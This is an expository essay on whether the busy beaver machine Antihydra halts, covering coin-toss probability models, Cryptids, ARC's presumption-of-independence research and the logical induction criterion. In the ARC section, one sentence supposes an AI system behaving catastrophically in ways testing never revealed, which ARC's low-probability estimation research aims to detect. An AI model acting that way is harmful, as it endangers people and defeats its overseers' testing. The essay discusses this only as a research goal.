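A busy beaver researcher who goes by mxdys noticed the machine's erratic behavior in June 2024, and another, Racheline, soon worked out the rule behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the rule as a short program, equivalent to this one:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
    if h % 2 == 0:
        c = c + 2
    else:
        c = c - 1
    h = h + h // 2
```

Here `h // 2` is half of h, rounded down, so h grows by about half in each round. The counter c rises by 2 when h is even and falls by 1 when h is odd. The program therefore halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

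The Turing machine stores c and h − 4 as two blocks of 1s and sweeps back and forth across the tape to update them. The first round takes 47 steps and the sixth takes 2,713. A program can skip most of this work and handle many rounds at once, because the parities of the next t values depend only on the last t binary digits of h. Greg Kuperberg's program works through t rounds on those digits alone, then accounts for the other digits with one multiplication by $3^t$.

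Researchers have followed Antihydra for $2^{38}$ (about 275 billion) rounds. At that point, h has about 161 billion binary digits, the counter is above $2^{37}$ (about 137 billion), and the Turing machine itself would have taken roughly $10^{97,000,000,000}$ steps.

### A coin-toss model

Suppose each value of h is even or odd with equal chance, independently of the others. Let P(n) be the chance that the counter ever reaches −1 if it now stands at n. One toss moves it to n − 1 or n + 2, so

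$$P(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(n-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(n+2),$$

with P(−1) = 1. The counter gains half a point per round on average, so P(n) must approach 0 as n grows.

Trying $P(n) = r^n$ turns the equation into $r^3 - 2r + 1 = 0$, which factors as $(r-1)(r^2+r-1) = 0$. The three roots are 1, about 0.618 and about −1.618. Only powers of 0.618 shrink toward 0, and the condition P(−1) = 1 then gives

$$P(n) = \left(\frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2}\right)^{n+1}.$$

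| Value of h | Parity | Counter afterward | Model's chance of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 61.8% |
| 8 | even | 2 | 23.6% |
| 12 | even | 4 | 9.0% |
| 18 | even | 6 | 3.4% |
| 27 | odd | 5 | 5.6% |
| 40 | even | 7 | 2.1% |
| 60 | even | 9 | 0.8% |

Before anyone looks at a single parity, the model favors halting. Three even values at the start make a halt unlikely, and the counter's upward drift does the rest. With the counter above $2^{37}$, the chance of halting is below

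$$\left(\frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2}\right)^{2^{37}} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-28,723,042,565}.$$

### Cryptids and "probvious" claims

The mathematician John Conway coined the word "probvious", from "probabilistic" and "obvious", for unproved statements that seem clearly true because of a probabilistic argument. BusyBeaverWiki's *Probvious* traces the word to a 2013 article in which he discussed a function that sends 2n to 3n, 4n + 1 to 3n + 1, and 4n + 3 to 3n + 2. An even number grows by a factor of 3/2, and an odd number shrinks to about 3/4 of its value. If even and odd numbers are equally common, the number grows by a factor of about 9/8 every two steps on average. It is therefore probvious that the sequence starting from 8 grows without limit, but Conway had no proof.

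Antihydra is probviously non-halting. It is also a Cryptid, a small machine whose halting is equivalent to a compact mathematical question that researchers believe is hard. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, Shawn Ligocki proposed the name in 2023 when announcing a machine called Bigfoot. Most small Cryptids resemble the Collatz problem, the problem of whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1.

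Antihydra only loosely resembles the Collatz problem, which concerns every starting number, while Antihydra has only one, as Brubaker explains in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. A closer comparison is the Collatz variant that uses 5x + 1 and starts from 7. That sequence also seems to grow forever, but nobody has proved that it does. Solving either problem wouldn't automatically solve the other, although the same methods might help with both.

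The definition of a Cryptid is partly subjective. Researchers debated it at length in August 2026, and Ligocki suggested treating Cryptid status as a matter of degree, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026). Ligocki noted that the only widely accepted examples rely on this Collatz-like randomness.

Cryptids are a small part of the remaining work on BB(6). BusyBeaverWiki's overview of BB(6) lists nine that are probviously non-halting, ten that are probviously halting (one of them standing for a family of similar machines), and one that could plausibly halt or run forever. The number of six-state holdouts, machines that nobody has seen halt or proved to run forever, fell from 1,104 in April 2026 to 608 by October 30, according to BusyBeaverWiki, counting machines that must share the same answer as a single holdout. AI solvers were a large factor in September's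 progress. About 12.8 million seven-state holdouts remain.

### Repeating a trial until it succeeds

The probviously halting machines include Lucy's Moonlight, which Racheline found in March 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lucy's Moonlight* gives its rules. The machine works in rounds, each starting with a number x that falls at every step while a second number, y, grows by a factor of about 8/3. A step lowers x by 1 if y is divisible by 3, and otherwise by 2. The machine halts if x is 1 when y leaves remainder 2 on division by 3.

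The model treats the three remainders as equally likely. On average x falls by 5/3 per step, so it lands on any particular value, including 1, with probability 3/5. The chance that y then has remainder 2 is 1/3, so each round has about a 1/5 chance of ending in a halt. Otherwise, another round starts with a far larger x. The chance of not halting within k rounds is $0.8^k$, which tends to 0, so under this model Lucy's Moonlight eventually halts with probability 1.

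A machine that is certain to halt in the model may still run too long for anyone to observe the halt. The value of x is 14 at the start of the first round, 11,292 at the start of the second, and a number with 2,902 digits at the start of the third. Each new round adds about one level to a tower of exponents. To beat the former six-state record, a number of steps described by a tower of more than fifteen 10s, the machine would have to get through about 13 more rounds without halting. The chance of that is $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%, which matches the estimate on BusyBeaverWiki.

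In the base-rate calculation, the longer a program ran without halting, the less likely it was to halt. Here, running longer doesn't lower that chance, because each failed round is followed by another with the same chance of success. A very long series of failures would instead be a reason to doubt the model.

The machine that could either halt or enter a permanent cycle has a similar design. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1LE_0LC0LB_1RD1LC_1RD1RA_1RF0LA_---1RE* describes how a number m falls by 3 when another number, n, is even and by 2 when n is odd, until m is 0, 1 or 2. If m ends at 2, the machine either halts or starts a new round, depending on n's parity. If m ends at 0 or 1, it either enters a permanent cycle or starts a new round.

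If we treat the parities as fair coin tosses, m ends at 2 with probability 2/5 and at 0 or 1 with probability 3/5. In either case, a new round follows half the time. A round therefore ends in a halt with probability 1/5, in a cycle with probability 3/10 and in another round with probability 1/2. Rounds continue until the program halts or enters a cycle, so the chance of halting is 1/5 divided by 1/2, or 2/5, which is Racheline's estimate.

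After four restarts, m already has more than a thousand digits, and later rounds are far too large for any computer to simulate. A credence of 0.4 is sensible. Unlike the credence for Antihydra, it probably won't change much unless someone finds a proof.

### How much to trust the tiny number

The coin-toss model is exact for some questions. If h starts at a number chosen at random from $2^t$ consecutive whole numbers, instead of at 8, the first t parities behave just like fair, independent tosses, because each of the $2^t$ possible parity sequences comes from exactly one starting value. The model therefore gives the correct share of starting values for which the program halts within any fixed number of rounds.

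Antihydra, however, always starts from 8, not from a random number. In binary, 8 is 1000 with only 0s to the left, and these digits determine every later parity. Mathematicians have proved only very weak results about these parities. They know that the sequence isn't Sturmian, which only excludes one of the simplest types of sequence that never become periodic.

The difficulty is related to an old problem about powers of 3/2. For some constant K, Antihydra's value after t rounds is $\lfloor K(3/2)^t \rfloor + 1$, where the brackets mean rounding down, so whether the machine halts depends on the parities of the rounded numbers. In 1968 Kurt Mahler asked whether there is a positive number ξ for which the fractional part of $\xi(3/2)^t$ is below one half for every t. If these fractional parts were evenly spread for every ξ, there would be no such number. They are evenly spread for almost every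 ξ, but nobody knows how to prove this for a particular one such as K.

A proof that Antihydra's values spread evenly would only establish that about half of them are even in the long run. It wouldn't by itself exclude a halt at some late round. Antihydra also doesn't have to be random to run forever. It is enough that odd values never make up more than two thirds of the values so far, but nobody can prove this weaker claim either.

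The numerical evidence fits the coin-toss model. Hydra, the two-state, five-symbol machine that Antihydra is named after, has a counter that follows the same +2 and −1 pattern. BusyBeaverWiki's *Hydra* reports a counter of 2,005,373 after four million rounds. The model gives an average of 2,000,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, so the result is 1.8 standard deviations above the average. A gap at least this large in either direction would happen by chance about 7% of the time. For another Cryptid, Space Needle, researchers look for a power of 2 in a sequence of growing numbers. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that none of the first 100 million terms is a power of 2, and that no term has more than 25 factors of 2. Among 100 million random numbers, the most factors of 2 in any one number would typically be about 26.

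These tests make it reasonable to expect Antihydra to run forever, but they can't justify a probability of halting as small as $10^{-28,723,042,565}$. Let d be the credence that the coin-toss model fails somewhere beyond the rounds already checked, q the chance of halting if it fails, and m the model's own figure. The total is

$$P(\text{halts}) = (1-d)\,m + d\,q .$$

If d and q were both 1%, a value invented for illustration, the total would be 0.0001, and m would be too small to affect it visibly. Following Antihydra for twice as many rounds would roughly double the number of zeros after the decimal point in m, but the total would stay at 0.0001 unless the new data also changed d or q.

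A good reason to keep q small is that a failure of randomness would have to favor odd numbers heavily and for a long time to bring the counter to −1. Even if 70% of all later values were odd, this would take about 1.4 trillion rounds. But patterns can change late, as one did in the center column of Wolfram's four-color automaton.

Log loss is also a reason to report 0.0001 rather than the much smaller m. If Antihydra never halts, reporting m instead of 0.0001 lowers the loss by about 0.00014 bits. If it does halt, the loss is about 13 bits for a report of 0.0001 and about 95 billion bits for a report of m. Only someone with practically no doubt about the model or the computer that ran the simulation should report m.

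### Estimates that someone later checked

Every six-state Cryptid on BusyBeaverWiki's list was still open at the end of October 2026, so the estimates for them could not be checked against outcomes. The answers are known for some similar programs and mathematical questions.

The five-state champion follows a Collatz-like rule that Pascal Michel identified in 1993. As Brubaker describes it, x starts at 0, and each step depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, the next value is (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, the next value is (5x + 22)/3, and if it is 2, the machine halts. If the remainders were random, the machine would halt with probability 1, usually within a few rounds.

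The machine does halt, but only at the fifteenth value, 12,284. Fourteen random remainders would all avoid 2 with probability $(2/3)^{14}$, or about 1 in 292. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because the machine is famous for running longer than about 48 million other halting machines, and a machine selected this way is likely to have avoided halting for unusually long by chance. The same selection affects the six-state holdouts, since Collatz-like machines that halted early are no longer on the list.

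A six-state machine had the same two possible outcomes as Racheline's 2/5 case, halting or cycling. She simulated it far enough to prove that it halts after about $10^{33,561,633}$ steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0RC_0LC0LB_0LD1LC_0LE1LA_0LF---_1RF1RA*. One result can't show whether such odds are calibrated, but results from a collection of these machines could.

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)* lists three more machines, each with two states and five symbols, for which an informal analysis implied halting. Later work confirmed that all three halt. In November 2026 mxdys also confirmed proofs for 22 others, which a researcher called prurq had produced with GPT-6 and the AI system Aristotle. Two of these halt and 20 run forever. But the settled machines are a biased sample, because the easiest machines to settle are those that halt within reach of a simulator or are regular enough for a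 proof. The remaining 37 holdouts may be different.

A random model of how often a machine passes some test is useful only if the machine can reach the test. Some early guesses were wrong about a machine's structure rather than its probabilities. Racheline first suggested that one six-state machine might be a Cryptid with an enormous running time, but BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1RA_1LC1LE_0LD0LB_0RA0RF_0LC0RA_1RD---* reports that further analysis found no clear way for it to halt.

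Treating steps as random clearly fails for a program that searches for positive whole numbers with $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ and halts if it finds them. There are about $N^2$ pairs of a and b up to a limit N, and about one number in $3N^2$ near $N^3$ is a cube. If the sums $a^3 + b^3$ were random numbers of their size, each doubling of N would add about the same expected number of solutions. The expected total would grow without limit, so the program should halt. It never does, because no solution exists. Leonhard Euler gave a proof of this in the eighteenth century, and later mathematicians filled a gap in it.

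For fourth powers, each doubling of N adds only about half as many expected solutions as the last, and for higher powers the expected number shrinks even faster. A search that has found nothing for a while will therefore probably never find anything. In 1965 James Randels described a Turing machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof in 1994 showed that this machine never halts, so the estimate was right.

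The calculation fails for cubes because there is a rule for combining the equation's solutions into new ones, so the sums are far from independent. The tiny probability estimated for Antihydra could be wrong mainly if Antihydra has a similar hidden rule.

### Formalizing the presumption of independence

Each of these calculations multiplies probabilities as if events were independent because nobody knows a specific connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether this practice can have exact rules, as proof does. Their starting point is a default for the average of a product,

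$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

to use until someone gives a reason why X and Y are correlated. *Probability* calculations are a special case in which X and Y are 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise.

For example, one whole number in four is divisible by 4, and one in six is divisible by 6. The default estimate for the share divisible by both is the product, 1/24. Someone then points out that every multiple of 4 is even, so it is also a multiple of 6 if it is divisible by 3. The improved estimate is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is exact.

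An argument of this kind differs from a proof because a later argument can overturn it, and from an experiment because it doesn't require sampling any numbers. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. It should accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing and reject spurious ones. This is difficult because someone can bias the estimate by presenting only the correlations that push it in one direction, even if each correlation is genuine.

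*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which continues this research, notes that Terence Tao had already used the presumption in 2012 to explain why the ABC conjecture in number theory is plausible. Christiano and colleagues added conditions that any satisfactory estimator should meet and described a simple candidate that fails. A later paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where the three worked, explored a further condition, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, just as someone who expects the next argument to raise their estimate should raise it now.

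By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved from this general problem to a more limited one. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that some algorithm can estimate any quantity at least as well from its structure as from random samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that does better than sampling for a simple type of neural network, when averaged over random weights. The algorithm estimates the network's average output for random inputs by tracking the averages, the variances and some of the correlations among the network's values at each layer. It ignores more complicated dependencies, though including more of them makes the estimate more accurate.

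ARC illustrates the difference from sampling by estimating the average of the Liouville function over the numbers up to $2^{30}$. The function is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd count. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of these numbers are checked, and 520 give +1 and 480 give −1. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. If values at different numbers are presumed independent, the 1,000 results provide no information about the others, whose expected total remains 0, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

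The second estimate relies on the presumption, which has strong support here. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped prove in November 2026, implies that the sum of the Liouville function up to $N$ grows barely faster than $\sqrt{N}$, the typical size of a sum of $N$ coin tosses scored as +1 or −1. At $N = 2^{30}$, a typical coin-toss average would be about 0.00003, so the sampling estimate of 0.04 is mostly noise. The proof doesn't show that the values are independent in every respect, but it confirms the coin-toss model's prediction about how fast their sum can grow.

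ARC expects that when such an estimate fails badly, there is a structural reason that someone could supply as a further argument. The rule for combining solutions in the cubes example is one such reason. By the same principle, if Antihydra ever halted, there should be an explanation of why its later values were so often odd. The principle is unproved, and it doesn't provide a way to find the explanation.

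ARC wants to use these methods to estimate how often an AI system would behave catastrophically, including when it has never done so in testing. A trained network is harder to analyze than a random one because training puts structure into its weights, and ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of adding such structure to an estimate. Antihydra is a much smaller program with the same difficulty, since averaging over random starting values is easy but the question is whether it halts from the specific starting value 8.

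## Logical induction as a standard for credences about programs

The coin-toss model estimates the chance of halting for one program at a time, and someone has to judge how far to trust each estimate. A general standard would specify which credences are reasonable for a reasoner who hasn't worked out the answers. The ordinary laws of probability can't be that standard, because they apply only to a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the weaker requirement that no efficient betting strategy should be able to win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement and used the requirement to derive several results about halting.

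### Credences as prices

The logical induction criterion treats credences as prices in a market that opens once a day, forever. It has four ingredients:

1. Every day, the reasoner gives each claim a credence, which is also the price of a share in that claim. A share in "M halts" is worth $1 if M halts and nothing if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.7, the reasoner must buy or sell these shares for 70 cents each.
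2. The reasoner receives a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
3. Traders buy and sell shares, knowing the day's number and all prices up to that day. An efficient trader can work out its strategy for day n within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. Each day, we value a trader's cash and shares in every case that is still open. An open case is a way of calling claims true or false that fits the theorems so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

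A logical inductor is a computable process whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Its price for a claim φ on day n is its credence in φ, written $P_n(\varphi)$ below.

Suppose M halts, the proof arrives on day 100, and a reasoner keeps its credence in "M halts" at 0.5 forever. A trader buys one share every day. By day 99 it has spent $49.50, and the theorems proved so far don't rule out losing all of it. On day 100 each of its 100 shares is worth $1, so it is $50 ahead. It gains another 50 cents every day after that, so it exploits the market. If the reasoner instead raises its credence to 1 on day 101, the trader's profit stops at $50, which the criterion allows.

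A trader can also profit without knowing anything about M. If a share of "M halts" costs 20 cents and a share of "M runs forever" costs 30 cents, the trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and exactly one of them is worth $1. The trader gains 50 cents in every case not yet ruled out, even if nobody ever finds out whether M halts.

On the classic defense of the probability laws, credences are irrational if they allow a sure loss, even if finding the bets would take a googol steps. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this standard by considering only efficient bettors and allowing a limited loss. Like Pettigrew, they judge bets by the cases that the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the criterion as only a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs.

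### How the algorithm meets the criterion

The algorithm works through a list that contains every efficient trader. Each entry pairs a program with a time limit, and a program that misses its limit makes no trade that day. On day n, only the first n traders on the list take part, and the algorithm does the following:

1. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any open case.
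2. It adds all the copies together into one combined trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total.
3. It looks for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whichever claims are true.

The combined trader gains less than $1 over all days. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, and the other copies could cancel at most $2 of them. The combined trader's gains would then be unlimited too, contradicting the $1 limit. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

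Suitable prices exist in step 3 because the criterion only admits traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. Suppose we raise the price of every claim the combined trader buys and lower the price of every claim it sells, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only claims that already cost $1 and sells only claims that already cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by trying one list of fractions after another.

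### Three results about halting

The results concern a family of programs $m_1, m_2, m_3, \dots$ whose texts are easy to produce: some procedure must write out $m_n$ in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n. The programs themselves may run for any length of time. Assume that the theorems come from consistent axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the following:

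- **Halting patterns.** If every $m_n$ halts, then $P_n(m_n \text{ halts}) \to 1$.
- **Provable non-halting patterns.** If the axioms prove of each $m_n$ that it runs forever, then $P_n(m_n \text{ halts}) \to 0$.
- **No expectation of halting soon.** If no $m_n$ halts, then for every computable function f, $P_n(m_n \text{ halts within } f(n) \text{ steps}) \to 0$, even if the axioms can't prove that any $m_n$ runs forever.

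All three follow from a more general theorem. If an efficient procedure lists claims that the axioms can prove, the credence on day n in the nth claim tends to 1, no matter how long after day n its proof arrives. If this credence were below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect $1, and repeat. It would risk less than $1 at a time and gain at least 10 cents each time, so it would exploit the market. The trader only has to keep betting on the same list, so it doesn't need to understand why the claims are true.

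The general theorem covers halting patterns because the record of a halting program's run amounts to a proof that the program halts. It also covers claims that a program halts within f(n) steps, because running the program for that many steps proves or disproves the claim.

A predictor that always answers 1 also learns every halting pattern, and one that always answers 0 meets the other two conditions. A logical inductor satisfies all three at once for every easily written family. The converging predictor described earlier, which gives credence $1/(t+2)$ to a program still running after t steps, does not. Suppose $m_n$ counts to $2^n$ and stops, and the predictor runs each program for n steps on day n. Its credence that $m_n$ halts is then $1/(n+2)$, which tends to 0 although every program in the family halts. A trader can exploit this by repeatedly buying shares in the claim that $m_n$ halts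 at these low prices.

### One family and three possible outcomes

A variation on Antihydra shows how the theorems fit together. Let $A_n$ be the Antihydra program with its counter starting at n instead of 0. The values of h are the same for every n, so the counter in $A_n$ is always n higher than Antihydra's own counter would be if we let Antihydra continue past −1. Exactly one of these must be true:

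- Antihydra's counter, if allowed to continue, falls without limit. Every $A_n$ then halts, and the credence on day n that $A_n$ halts tends to 1.
- The counter has a lowest value, and Peano arithmetic can prove that some $A_n$ runs forever. It can then prove the same for every larger n, since a higher starting counter only makes halting harder. The credence that $A_n$ halts tends to 0.
- The counter has a lowest value, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that any $A_n$ runs forever. All but finitely many of these programs do run forever. The credence that $A_n$ halts within f(n) steps tends to 0 for every computable f, even if f(n) is a tower of n 10s.

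Nobody knows which of the three cases holds, although the coin-toss model strongly favors a counter with a lowest value. A logical inductor's credences will eventually behave as described for whichever case holds, even without this information in advance.

The algorithm can produce these credences long before a simulation would finish. Its running time on day n is a computable function of n, and some families of halting programs have running times that grow faster. For such a family, the algorithm eventually gives nearly correct credences sooner than running the programs would give the answers. For ordinary programs, however, the algorithm is so slow that running the program is much quicker.

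### Calibration and apparent randomness

The criterion also implies a form of calibration. Suppose the axioms can prove or disprove every claim on an easily written list, and infinitely many of the claims have a credence between about 0.79 and 0.81 on their own day, which is day n for the nth claim. If the share of true claims among these converges, its limit is in that range. If the share doesn't converge, it still returns to the range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

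The exception for shares that never settle matters when claims are correlated. Suppose programs come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to a different remote digit of pi, and its programs all halt if that digit is even and all loop if it is odd. A predictor that can't work out the digits should give each program a credence of 0.5 of halting. But the block of 1,000 makes up 90% of the programs so far, so once it is included, either at least 90% or at most 10% of them have halted. The predictor looks badly calibrated at the end of this block and every later one, although 0.5 was the sensible credence each time.

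Garrabrant and colleagues get a stronger result if feedback arrives in time. Suppose an efficient rule selects claims spaced far enough apart that one can work out the answer to each before the next comes up. Then the difference between the average credence in the selected claims and the share that are true tends to 0. The rule may use the market's own prices to choose the claims, so even a trader that looks for patterns in those prices can't find a lasting bias.

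Some families of programs have no pattern that an efficient trader can use. For example, let $m_n$ compute a digit of pi at a position that grows extremely fast with n, halt if the digit is 7, and otherwise loop. Suppose that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select infinitely many of these digits so that the frequency of 7s among them differs from one in ten. The credence that $m_n$ halts then tends to 0.1. If the price stayed below $0.09, a trader could keep buying shares. About a tenth of them would pay $1, so the trader would gain at least a cent per share on average.

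This theorem also holds if the right credence varies from program to program. Suppose an efficient test sorts a family of programs into two groups, with 80% of the first group halting and 20% of the second, and no efficient rule does better. The credences then tend to 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, like those of the sorting predictor in the earlier example. A constant credence of 0.5 would let a trader buy shares in the first group and sell shares in the second, for an average gain of 30 cents per share. The criterion therefore requires calibration and at least as much resolution as efficient tests can provide.

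The limit is 0.1 only if remote digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, which nobody has proved. The coin-toss model for Antihydra relies on the same kind of assumption. A logical inductor doesn't depend on it, because if an efficient rule for predicting the digits exists, some trader on the algorithm's list uses it, and the prices eventually reflect it.

A logical inductor also can't keep expecting its credences to rise or fall on average. In the limit, its credence in the nth claim on day n equals its day-n expected value for its credence in that claim on any specified later day.

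### Claims about the inductor's own credence

The earlier diagonal construction also works against a logical inductor. It gives a program $D_n$ that compares the inductor's day-n credence in "$D_n$ halts" with 1/2. If that credence is clearly below 1/2, $D_n$ halts, so traders who know the construction buy shares in "$D_n$ halts". If it is 1/2 or more, $D_n$ loops, so they sell.

A trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so a trader that switches from buying to selling around 50 cents must pass through a price at which it does neither. If it could switch abruptly at 50 cents, there would be no such price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credence in "$D_n$ halts" tends to 1/2 as n grows. More generally, if a claim is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, the credence tends to p, for any fixed fraction p strictly between 0 and 1.

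They compare this to being asked by a friend with a very precise brain scanner how likely you are to give this very claim a credence below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your credence is above 80%, which makes the claim false. If you become confident that you won't, it is below 80%, which makes the claim true. The only stable credence is one so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as above or below.

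With a threshold of 0.8, the price ends up just below 0.8 on about 80% of days and at or just above it on the rest, provided these shares settle down, because traders could profit from any other split. With a threshold of 1/2, the credence is close to 1/2 every time, so the squared error is close to 1/4, the minimum found earlier for such programs. The uncertainty about any particular $D_n$ is temporary. Once the day-n price exists, anyone can compare it with 1/2, and the inductor's later credences about that program tend to 0 or 1.

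### Programs that run forever without a proof

A credence can converge to 0 only if the axioms disprove the claim. If a machine runs forever but the axioms can't prove that it does, the credence that it halts therefore has a positive limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. The argument for it uses a trader who buys one share in the claim that the machine halts when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and another each time the price halves again. This trader never spends more than $1. If the price tended to 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Because the axioms never rule out halting, it would always remain possible that all those shares pay, so the trader would exploit the market.

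A lower bound on the limit depends on how complicated the claim is:

$$P_\infty(\varphi) \ge C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)},$$

where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a language whose programs mark their own end, and C is a positive constant. This can be an extremely small number. But the only general upper bound for a claim the axioms can't prove is $1 - C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$, which is extremely close to 1. The theorems therefore allow a credence of 0.001, or of 0.9, in the halting of a machine that never halts.

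Suppose that almost every $A_n$ in the Antihydra family runs forever, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this for any of them. The axioms are then consistent with all the $A_n$ halting, and the credences in all these claims stay above one fixed positive number, by another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. The day-n credence that $A_n$ halts therefore doesn't tend to 0. Under the coin-toss model, by contrast, the chance that $A_n$ halts is $0.618^{n+1}$, which is below $10^{-21}$ at n = 100. A trader who believed the coin-toss model could sell shares in "$A_n$ halts" forever without exploiting the market, because Peano arithmetic would never prove that those bets had won.

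Whether this is a fault depends on what the credences are for. If a machine runs forever, a positive credence that it halts will never be confirmed. Without a proof that the machine runs forever, further computation won't correct that credence, even if it is large.

One defense is that the inductor learns only from theorems. Peano arithmetic has unintended interpretations, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these, a machine that really runs forever "halts", but the number of steps it takes is one of the extra "numbers". No theorem rules out such interpretations, so the inductor has no proof that they are wrong. A person who understands what a step is can rule them out, but only by relying on something beyond the axioms.

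Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that non-dogmatism lets someone add a new axiom later. If the axiom is consistent with the old ones, the inductor's credences conditional on it form a logical inductor for the enlarged system. This is useful, but it is a weak reason for positive credence in halting. Adding the true axiom "M runs forever" only requires a credence in halting below 1, and the axiom that requires a positive credence, "M halts", is false.

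A better reason is that, as Garrabrant and colleagues explain, no computable process can approach certainty in every true universal claim and also have credences that obey the laws of probability in the limit. "M runs forever" is a universal claim, since it states that M hasn't halted at any step. The converging predictor does approach certainty about every program, but it gives credences only to halting claims and doesn't account for how they relate to the rest of arithmetic. A logical inductor gives credences to all arithmetical claims and makes them consistent in the limit, so it can't approach certainty in every true universal claim.

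The positive credence therefore makes sense for a system that has to reason about all of arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to a particular machine. For example, the machine Z halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. An inductor that learns only from ZFC's theorems may end up with almost any credence that Z halts, while someone who trusts ZFC has good reason to keep their credence low. Asking whether Z halts within f(n) steps avoids the problem, because the inductor's credence on day n that it does tends to 0 for every computable f.

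### No guarantee on any particular day

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. If we change all of a logical inductor's credences to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because one bad day gives traders only a limited profit. The same is true of a billion bad days. Satisfying the criterion therefore implies nothing about the credences on any particular day.

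There is also no algorithm that computes when the credences become good, for nearly the same reason as with the converging predictor. Suppose one could compute, for every provable claim and every margin of error, a deadline by which the credence is within that margin of 1. An algorithm could then decide which claims are provable, because the credence in an unprovable claim has a limit below 1 and would eventually miss one of the deadlines. There is therefore no general way to know whether the inductor has already learned the relevant pattern for an individual program such as Antihydra.

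The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day, it searches through possible lists of prices and checks each list against every combination of true and false for the claims that the traders want to trade. With 300 claims, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations for each list. Even simple traders also start very late. If the algorithm lists traders in order of length, one with a 100-bit description comes at about position $2^{100}$ and makes no trades until about day $2^{100}$.

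Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that combines all computable hypotheses but that no computer can carry out. They note that one could use a smaller class of traders, such as those limited to linear time, but the guarantees would be weaker. The algorithm also can't concentrate on a chosen question, such as one about a particular program, because it spreads its work over whatever claims its traders trade.

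### What a trained network could have in common with it

A neural network that learns to predict halting also improves by correcting its predictable errors. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.7 to every program with a certain kind of loop, and all such programs in its training data halt. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, will tend to raise those credences toward 1. In a logical inductor, traders have a similar effect on prices when they buy shares in the claims that these programs halt. In both cases, the credences can improve before anyone has a general proof about the loop.

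Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment to bring the two closer together. The experimenter would choose a limited subject, collect some very fast traders, and use gradient descent to find prices at which the traders make almost no trades. The researchers left open whether the resulting system would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

None of the theorems in "Logical Induction" applies to an ordinary trained network. With fixed weights and only the program's text as input, a network gives the same credence to "M halts" every day. If that credence is below 1, then once M is proved to halt, a trader can buy a share every day and profit without limit. The network therefore isn't a logical inductor, even if its credences are excellent. Further training could correct this error, but nobody has shown that gradient descent eventually removes every error that an efficient trader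 could exploit. Training reduces the average loss on a particular collection of programs, while the logical induction criterion covers every easily written family, including families outside that collection.

The criterion can still suggest tests for a network. Suppose a network gives a credence of 0.6 to "M halts within a thousand steps" and 0.5 to "M halts". A trader can sell a share in the narrower claim for 60 cents and buy a share in the broader one for 50 cents. The trader gains 10 cents if M halts within a thousand steps or never halts, and $1.10 if M halts later. Anyone can find the network's mistake by comparing the two credences, without running M.

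## What can be predicted within a fixed time budget

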